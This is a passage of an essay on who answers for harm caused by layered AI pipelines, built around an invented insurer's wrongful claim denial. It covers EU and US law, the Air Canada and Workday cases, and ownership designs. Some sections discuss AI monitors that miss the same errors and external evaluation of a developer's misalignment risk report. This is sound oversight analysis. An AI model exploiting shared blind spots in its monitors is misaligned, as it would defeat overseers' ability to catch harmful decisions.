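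### The European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it gives the claimant no right to compensation. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its results and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who has only 15 seconds for each file would have little of the necessary support, even with the authority to override the system.

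These duties were due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, before the original date could take effect.

Neither article would apply to the invented insurer anyway, because its pipeline decides home claims, and Annex III's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to grant or reclaim essential benefits, so a modern Robodebt that used AI could fall under the Act.

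The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. It explicitly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the claimant couldn't use it to recover the denied payment, though she might try to claim for the ruined floors.

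The directive makes claims easier to prove. A claimant who shows that her case is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

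The directive makes manufacturers jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same damage. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so an insurer that assembled its own pipeline from three suppliers' models might be one. Courts have not yet settled how broadly this rule applies.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. In negligence claims, including those against deployers, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it later did so. A claimant who accuses the manager of choosing a careless sampling rate must therefore rely on national law. She may find it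 easier to prove a case against the manufacturer of a defective judge than against the company that decided how to use it.

### The American rules

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a California court, neither the insurer nor the task agent's supplier could escape liability by blaming the task agent.

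AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to somebody else's fault. Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines therefore still applies in a weaker form. The insurer can't simply blame the model, but it can argue that no reasonable insurer would have expected a model to misread this exclusion. That would be hard to argue for an insurer whose own tests show that the judges miss a fifth of wrongful denials.

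Connecticut has a similar rule for employment. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026, employers there have been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated tool.

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and the bill is now a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

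The claimant is a third party in relation to the task agent's developer, so such a clause might help her. That would depend largely on whether misreading an exclusion counts as an "unintended action". The phrase better fits a model that breaks into another company's systems than one that does its assigned job badly. It also isn't clear that the clause would cover the judges, which approved another model's harmful decision.

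Other proposals also concentrate on developers. A draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would treat frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party has substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability along the whole value chain, so a claimant could collect from whichever company could pay, but only after a court had found that the model caused harm that the law compensates.

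### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page on the site, where Air Canada stated that passengers couldn't claim the discount after travelling. The airline refused him a refund.

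In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

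The claim against Air Canada succeeded as negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to consider whether the airline had taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. It found that Air Canada had not. The correct page on its website was, in effect, a second layer of protection, but the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of the site more than another.

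This was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. It involved one company and one system, and the tribunal didn't need to ask who had built the chatbot or whether the supplier should share the cost. But it illustrates that a customer who deals with a single business may need to know little about the technology.

### Workday's screening software

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the supplier can be liable to people who never dealt with it directly. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and each application failed. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. He doesn't claim that Workday was or would have been his employer (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025).

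In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. If the employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting candidates to Workday's software, the anti-discrimination statutes could apply to Workday directly. She reasoned that treating software differently from human decision-makers could seriously weaken those statutes. Her reasoning depends on statutes that mention an employer's agents, so it doesn't automatically make the judges' supplier liable for a wrongful insurance denial.

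In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the same court took the early step of granting preliminary certification of a nationwide collective for the age claim, so that other applicants could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday could still present evidence after discovery, when the parties exchange documents.

Workday has lost several arguments since then. It argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over practices that disadvantage older people without any intent to discriminate. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but Judge Lin allowed the claims. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She had ruled in June that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must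 Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse a broader class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's arguments, several of which amount to a problem of many hands. Two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data. Each customer decides whether to enable the features and how to configure them. Each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, and Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It adds that applicants report the same rejections and unanswered applications from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

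That last argument is about causation and could be strong if the data support it. The others may matter more for whether thousands of applicants can sue together than for whether Workday could be liable to one of them. The court is set to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### Delegation that no human chose

On the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan argues that existing liability rules no longer fit multi-agent systems. The rules assume that somebody chose a particular AI system and that its developer is identifiable. But a coordinating agent may now pick specialist agents from other companies while it is running, in which case no human has chosen the combination.

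Her argument doesn't apply to the insurer's pipeline as described so far, because somebody at the insurer signed a contract with each of the three suppliers. Suppose instead that the task agent sends the exclusion to an outside agent that specialises in policy wording, and that agent queries a third company's agent about the weather. Nobody at the insurer knows that either outside agent exists.

Srinivasan thinks this causes trouble for three doctrines. The rules on component parts assume that an assembler chose the parts beforehand. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions, and she argues that the chain of authority breaks when agents hire one another. Joint liability requires evidence of what each company contributed, which usually doesn't exist because systems rarely record what passes between agents.

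The simplest reply is that the deployer is still answerable. The insurer authorised the task agent to decide claims and consult other agents, and its failure to ask which ones doesn't release it from its contract. The claimant doesn't need to know about the weather agent, just as Moffatt didn't need to know who had programmed the chatbot. Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of three companies loses the defence of autonomy. This seems mistaken, since AB 316 applies to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI. It does lack a rule for dividing the loss between them.

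Her point about evidence is better, though courts faced similar problems long before computers. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't tell which doctor or nurse had caused it. California's Supreme Court let him proceed against everyone who had been in charge of him, which in effect required them to explain what had happened. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion and a pellet hit his eye. The same court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his.

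Neither case would fully solve the insurer's problem. The hospital staff were jointly in charge of an unconscious man, whereas the company behind the weather agent has never heard of the claimant. Both hunters were careless, but the weather agent may have given a good answer.

The gap is therefore real, but it affects the claimant less than Srinivasan suggests. It mostly affects the insurer, which will struggle to recover money from suppliers it can't identify. The gap is more serious for a stranger with no contract, such as a shopkeeper whose website crashes because somebody's AI assistant delegated work to a chain of other agents. The assistant's owner may have been careful, and may have no money. *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* (Rens and Haller, 2025) recommends making service providers liable, in part because they are often best placed to pay. Ability to pay is a sensible reason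 for choosing a defendant, but it has little to do with who deserves blame.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent. She also wants legislators to choose a rule for dividing liability, and one of her options is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible. In the insurer's case, that developer may have supplied an agent that consults outsiders only with the customer's permission. If so, it would be fairer to presume that the insurer is mainly responsible, because it gave that permission.

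### Whether layered checking shows reasonable care

Proof that three judges and a meta-evaluator examined the denial doesn't help the insurer against the contract claim, because care is irrelevant to that claim. It can matter to a negligence claim, but a court would want to know what each layer checked.

In *Egan v. Mutual of Omaha* (1979), California's Supreme Court held that an insurer can't reasonably and in good faith deny a claim without thoroughly investigating the grounds for denial. An automated judge that only confirms that a denial cites a clause hasn't investigated whether the clause applies. Using three such judges doesn't change that, nor does buying the meta-evaluator from a different company. The claimant's lawyer could cite Kohli's finding that models from different companies make many of the same errors.

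Following common industry practice helps a defendant but doesn't rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned of a storm, although few owners provided them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new precautions.

Hand later suggested a test for which precautions are worth taking. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*. Courts don't apply this as a strict formula, but it shows what the insurer would have to justify.

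The precaution here might be having people read every denial before it goes out. If the judges err independently, there are 2,026 denials a day. At 12 minutes each and 50 dollars an hour, reading them would cost about 20,300 dollars and could prevent 26 wrongful denials, at about 780 dollars each. If the judges all miss the same claims, there are 2,100 denials, 100 of them wrongful, and the cost falls to 210 dollars for each one prevented. Even if the reviewers missed a third of the errors, the cost in the first case would stay below 1,200 dollars. That is too much to spend on a claim for a freezer of spoiled food, but very little compared with a claim for a damaged house. A manager who has people review the same 2% of both kinds of claim would find that policy hard to defend.

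The insurer's test records could help either side. Monthly measurements of each judge's miss rate show that somebody was monitoring the judges, but they also prove that the manager knew wrongful denials were going out. The insurer is no safer if it doesn't measure, since a court can ask what a reasonable insurer would have found out.

A company may also prefer to keep its tests private. In June 2026, Judge Lin ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company didn't have to hand it over, according to Law360. American courts generally don't let a party rely on privileged material while withholding it from the other side, so a company that wants credit for its tests will usually have to disclose them. Connecticut's human rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing but doesn't have to, and the testing doesn't guarantee protection, according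 to Mills.

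## How can responsibility be assigned before anything goes wrong?

The insurer can name a person in advance whose job is to act on its test results. If it doesn't, and somebody sues, a court has to work out afterwards whose job it was. Thompson thinks organisations should name such a person, and that the person should answer for how the organisation works as well as for particular decisions.

### Overseers of the structure

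After a failure, people often look for whoever designed the faulty arrangement. Thompson points out that this search usually meets the same problem of many hands. An arrangement results from many decisions over many years. Some of the people who made those decisions have left, and others had either knowledge of the defect or the power to fix it, but not both.

He proposes what he calls prospective design responsibility. An organisation investigates past failures mainly to prevent future ones, which requires separating structural defects from individual errors. It then names overseers to monitor the structure and either change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this and a defect causes another failure, the overseers are clearly to blame, however many people contributed to the failure.

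The insurer currently has no overseer. Without deciding claims herself, an overseer would find out whether anyone tells the analyst when the legal team rewords an exclusion, whether the judges and the meta-evaluator miss the same claims, and whether a 2% sample is still large enough.

The investigation still has to establish who did what. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 wrote that "information was not shared", but did not say who had failed to share it. Thompson complains that a reader can't tell from this which office to redesign.

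He also insists on creating new posts rather than adding a line to existing job descriptions. He admits the irony of treating a problem of many hands by adding more, but argues that the new people would do only oversight and have no interest that conflicts with it. The American agency that regulated offshore drilling before the Gulf oil spill was also responsible for promoting it, and the government later split the agency into three. The insurer's manager has a similar conflict if she has to cut the cost of processing claims and also catch wrongful denials.

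Thompson prefers to put overseers side by side, each with a different perspective, because a higher authority tends to repeat the work of the one below and then needs an overseer of its own. He accepts a higher authority if it does a different job. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have an independent board assign an agency to each new security without reviewing the ratings itself, though the final law left this out. An insurer could similarly have a committee outside the claims department choose who tests the judges, whereas its meta-evaluator largely repeats the judges' work.

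### Independence and knowledge

Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, so that they can't plead compulsion or ignorance. But much of the knowledge they need comes from working inside an organisation for years and from friendships with colleagues, so "knowing more may require depending more". The insurer's analyst knows which instructions the judges have had and why, but her pay depends on the manager whose decisions she would have to criticise. An outside consultant could criticise the manager freely, but might never learn that the legal team had reworded an exclusion.

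Anthropic has recently given outside evaluators more access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the nonprofit evaluator METR, had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Under that arrangement, Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like an employee's and would publish its results. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

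The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers move faster.

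The access did produce knowledge that outsiders lacked. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares Anthropic's public and private reports on how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, Anthropic described the effect as "not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

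Independence is harder to establish. A month before the new terms, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic has a rule against evaluators owning shares in the company, but the rule doesn't cover friendships. METR's public disagreement is some evidence that it can be critical, although the disagreement was mild and concerned one threshold.

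The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a regulator with legal powers, while METR can only report what it finds. Thompson's overseers may also only be able to make recommendations, in which case someone inside the company has to answer for how the company responds to them.

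Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others. Using several evaluators resembles the side-by-side oversight that Thompson prefers. He warns that such overseers can be hard to coordinate and may conflict, and he suggests regular joint meetings and a rule about whose view takes priority.

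An insurer that brought in a tester on such terms should ensure that the tester has the same right as METR to disclose that the company has withheld something. Readers of the tester's report would then at least know that evidence was missing.

### Who would answer for the storm-damage denial

The insurer could assign ownership of its decisions in several ways:

| Design | Who answers for the denial | What the design needs |
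|---|---|---|
| A named person for every denial | The employee who approved it | About 51 reviewers |
| An owner for each batch | Whoever released that batch | Batches in which errors are likely to be alike, and the power to hold one back |
| An owner for the whole pipeline | One executive, if she let the fault arise or continue | Authority over every layer, and figures on how the layers fail together |
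| An owner for each layer | The analyst for the judges, and other people for the other layers | Somebody to look after the gaps |
| The firm alone | The insurer, but nobody in particular inside it | Money, and a complaints process that leads to changes |

At 12 minutes a file, a reviewer can read 40 of the day's roughly 2,026 denials, so reading them all would take 51 reviewers. Each could fairly answer for the denials she approved. With the present five reviewers, each would have to approve about 405 denials a day, at 71 seconds apiece, and would have the authority to decide but not enough time to use it properly.

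Assigning responsibility by batch takes fewer people than assigning it for each decision. Suppose the insurer groups denials into batches of about 100 that rely on the same exclusion, and each batch has an owner who has ten files read before releasing it. Five reviewers can handle the resulting workload of roughly 200 files a day. If the task agent has misread an exclusion and 20 of the 100 denials are wrong, there is a 90% chance that the ten files include at least one of them. The owner can then hold back the whole batch. A review after release would have found about two of the 20, but all of them would already have gone out. If the storm-damage denial is the only mistake in its batch, however, it has a 10% chance of being read. The owner could still answer for how she checked the batch, but it would be unfair to blame her for missing that one file.

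Separate owners for each layer would know their own layers well, but they could all meet their targets while the pipeline failed. The judges' owner could show that each judge misses 20% of wrongful denials, and the meta-evaluator's owner could show that it misses half of an ordinary mix. Neither figure measures whether the layers miss the same claims, and neither owner's job includes finding out.

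An owner for the whole pipeline would be responsible for how its layers work together. She could require a joint test of the layers, and she would have to explain to the claimant why the insurer accepts some wrongful denials. The owner would be to blame for this claimant's denial only if better oversight would have caught the error. Holding the firm liable regardless of fault would get the claimant her money, but the firm could pay her without changing the judges' instructions.

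These designs can be combined. The insurer could answer to the claimant, one executive could answer to the insurer for the pipeline, and the layer owners could answer to that executive. The insurer could also reserve individual approval for denials that might leave someone without a home. The theorem on voids and fragmentation is a reason to expect several people to answer for different features of a failure, so it is important that the insurer writes down beforehand who answers for what.

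### Bankers and self-driving cars

Britain has tried something similar in finance. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime has covered banks since 2016 and insurers, in its present form, since 2018. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but they must prove that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager but reversed this before the rule took effect.

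An insurer that buys its judges from a supplier is in a position much like that of the bank TSB in 2018. That April, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised its main supplier properly, and had relied too readily on that supplier's assurances that it was ready. The supplier in turn depended on other companies. Under this standard, a manager can't satisfy her duty merely by passing on a supplier's claim that its judges work.

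Most of the evidence that the regime changed behaviour comes from firms' own reports. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. However, firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working, and the survey had no comparison group. Regulators have fined few senior managers, which could mean that managers became more careful or that cases are hard to prove.

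The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility from the user to a company. A vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as dangerous driving. She still has duties such as insuring the car, and she can lose the immunity if she doesn't take over in time when the car signals her to. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates an injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

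The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in late 2027, so nobody knows yet whether it will make companies more careful. The Act also wouldn't have protected the driver in Tempe, because its immunity covers only authorised vehicles and hers was a test car.

An insurer could still borrow the rule about handing over control. A reviewer would become responsible for a case only after it had reached her with a clear warning and enough time to act. Employees who answer the phone would never be responsible for a denial that the pipeline made.

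### What current guidance recommends

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends dividing responsibilities among the teams inside a company and, through contracts, among its suppliers. It also recommends requiring human approval before actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, and checking whether that approval still works, since people may come to trust the system too much. For the insurer, this would mean naming an owner for each layer and having a person approve each of the most serious denials.

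The August 2026 Australian report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an identifiable party be answerable for each agent, the business process it carries out and its guardrails. But it also argues that governance has to target the whole system, because some failures arise only when agents interact. Owners of individual agents could easily overlook two of the risk factors it lists: shared blind spots among agents built on the same model, and the absence of any check on whether the final output meets the user's overall aim.

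How much an owner can control depends on who runs the agents. The Australian report distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. Its example of the first is an internal claims-processing pipeline. The insurer could govern its own pipeline this way, even though it bought the models. That would change if the task agent consulted a weather agent run by another company. The pipeline's owner could forbid the consultation, but she couldn't inspect or repair the weather agent.

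In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of 29 experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72% agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral. One panellist, Amit Shah, called the idea of an autonomous decision maker "blame laundering with better vocabulary". These results are opinions, and they don't establish which person should take the blame if agents can't.

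Two of the organisers' recommendations are in tension. One is to "name a human accountable for every decision". The next is to "govern the system, not the agent", so that responsibility reaches the developers, the deploying company and the people who set the system's scope. SmarterArticles observes that naming a person is much easier than sharing responsibility, and that a court or newspaper will look for a name first.

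The conflict depends partly on what the first recommendation means. If every decision needs a person who approved it, the insurer needs 51 reviewers or has to pretend that five are enough. If every decision only needs somebody who must answer for it, one executive can answer for all 10,000 claims a day, but only by governing the system. The second reading is more sensible at high volume. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a person should always consider a claim before the insurer refuses it, but naming an owner can't meet that demand, which is about how claims are decided.

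MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* proposes "narrative responsibility" as an alternative to looking for one culprit. This approach traces the story behind a failure and spreads responsibility across teams. It would suit an investigation into the storm-damage denial, since several teams contributed. It seems less suitable as the only arrangement before a failure, because each team could reasonably expect another to be checking how policy changes reach the judges.

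### How ownership can go wrong

Naming an owner may only mean choosing the scapegoat in advance. SmarterArticles warns that blame could fall on an employee who signed off a system that she didn't design, couldn't fully inspect and had little power to stop, which would make her a moral crumple zone. The best protection is to choose someone senior enough to change the system, as the Senior Managers Regime is meant to ensure. Even this doesn't guarantee a fair division of blame. Abarca appears to be the only individual whom regulators fined over TSB's failure, though many people worked on the project. But he had the authority to demand better evidence from the supplier, which a reviewer with 71 seconds per file does not have.

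Owners may also protect themselves in ways that harm other people. Suppose the insurer blames its pipeline owner only for wrongful denials, and each judge also objects to 5% of correct denials. Under the majority rule, the panel blocks about 15 of the day's 2,000 correct denials. If the owner gives every judge a veto, it blocks about 285. If the judges' errors are independent, the change would cut the wrongful denials that go out from 26 to 2. That might be worthwhile for house claims, but the owner has no reason to check, because the 270 extra mistakes don't count against her. An owner blamed only for overpayments would have the opposite incentive.

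People can also act defensively by agreeing with the machine, as with the recruiting director who felt that any departure from its recommendation would need defending. SmarterArticles describes a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer and colleagues. Having to explain decisions tended to push employees into going along with the AI if those conversations no longer taught them anything.

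The remedy for both problems is to count errors in each direction and judge owners by how they made their decisions. In a 1999 review of psychological experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability is most likely to improve thinking when people know beforehand that they will have to justify their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants tend to provide it.

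People with real authority don't always use it defensively. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. This is encouraging, but these figures leave out the AI's mistakes that the radiologists failed to override, and the radiologists were specialists who looked at the scans themselves.

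A named owner may also lack the authority to act. The 11 September commission recommended a national intelligence director with personal responsibility for coordinating the agencies. Congress created the post, but Thompson notes that its holder never received the necessary authority over budgets and staff. The newsletter article *Responsibility Before Automation* suggests asking what happens when an overseer says no. The insurer can test this with a drill in which the owner suspends all home-insurance denials for an hour without warning. If she first needs permission from the manager whose costs would rise, the manager is the real owner.

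### When it is fair to hold an owner responsible

Thompson's tests, the British banking rules and the European requirements for human overseers point to similar conditions. It is fair to blame a named owner for a failure in her area if:

- she had accepted a written description of what she would answer for;
- she could change or stop that part of the system, and had the time, staff and money to do so when necessary;
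- she had the relevant information, or would have had it if she had asked the questions her job required;
- a careful person in her position would have acted differently.

The third condition matters most for an overseer, because much of her job is finding things out. Suppose the insurer appointed a pipeline owner in January, the legal team reworded the exclusion in March, and nobody updated the judges. If she had never asked how changes in policy wording reach the pipeline, she would be to blame for that gap, since insurers reword their policies regularly. If she had set up a procedure for reporting changes and the legal team ignored it, whoever ran that team would be to blame. If she had asked for money to build the procedure and the executive above her had refused, the executive would have to justify that decision, so she should keep a copy of the request.
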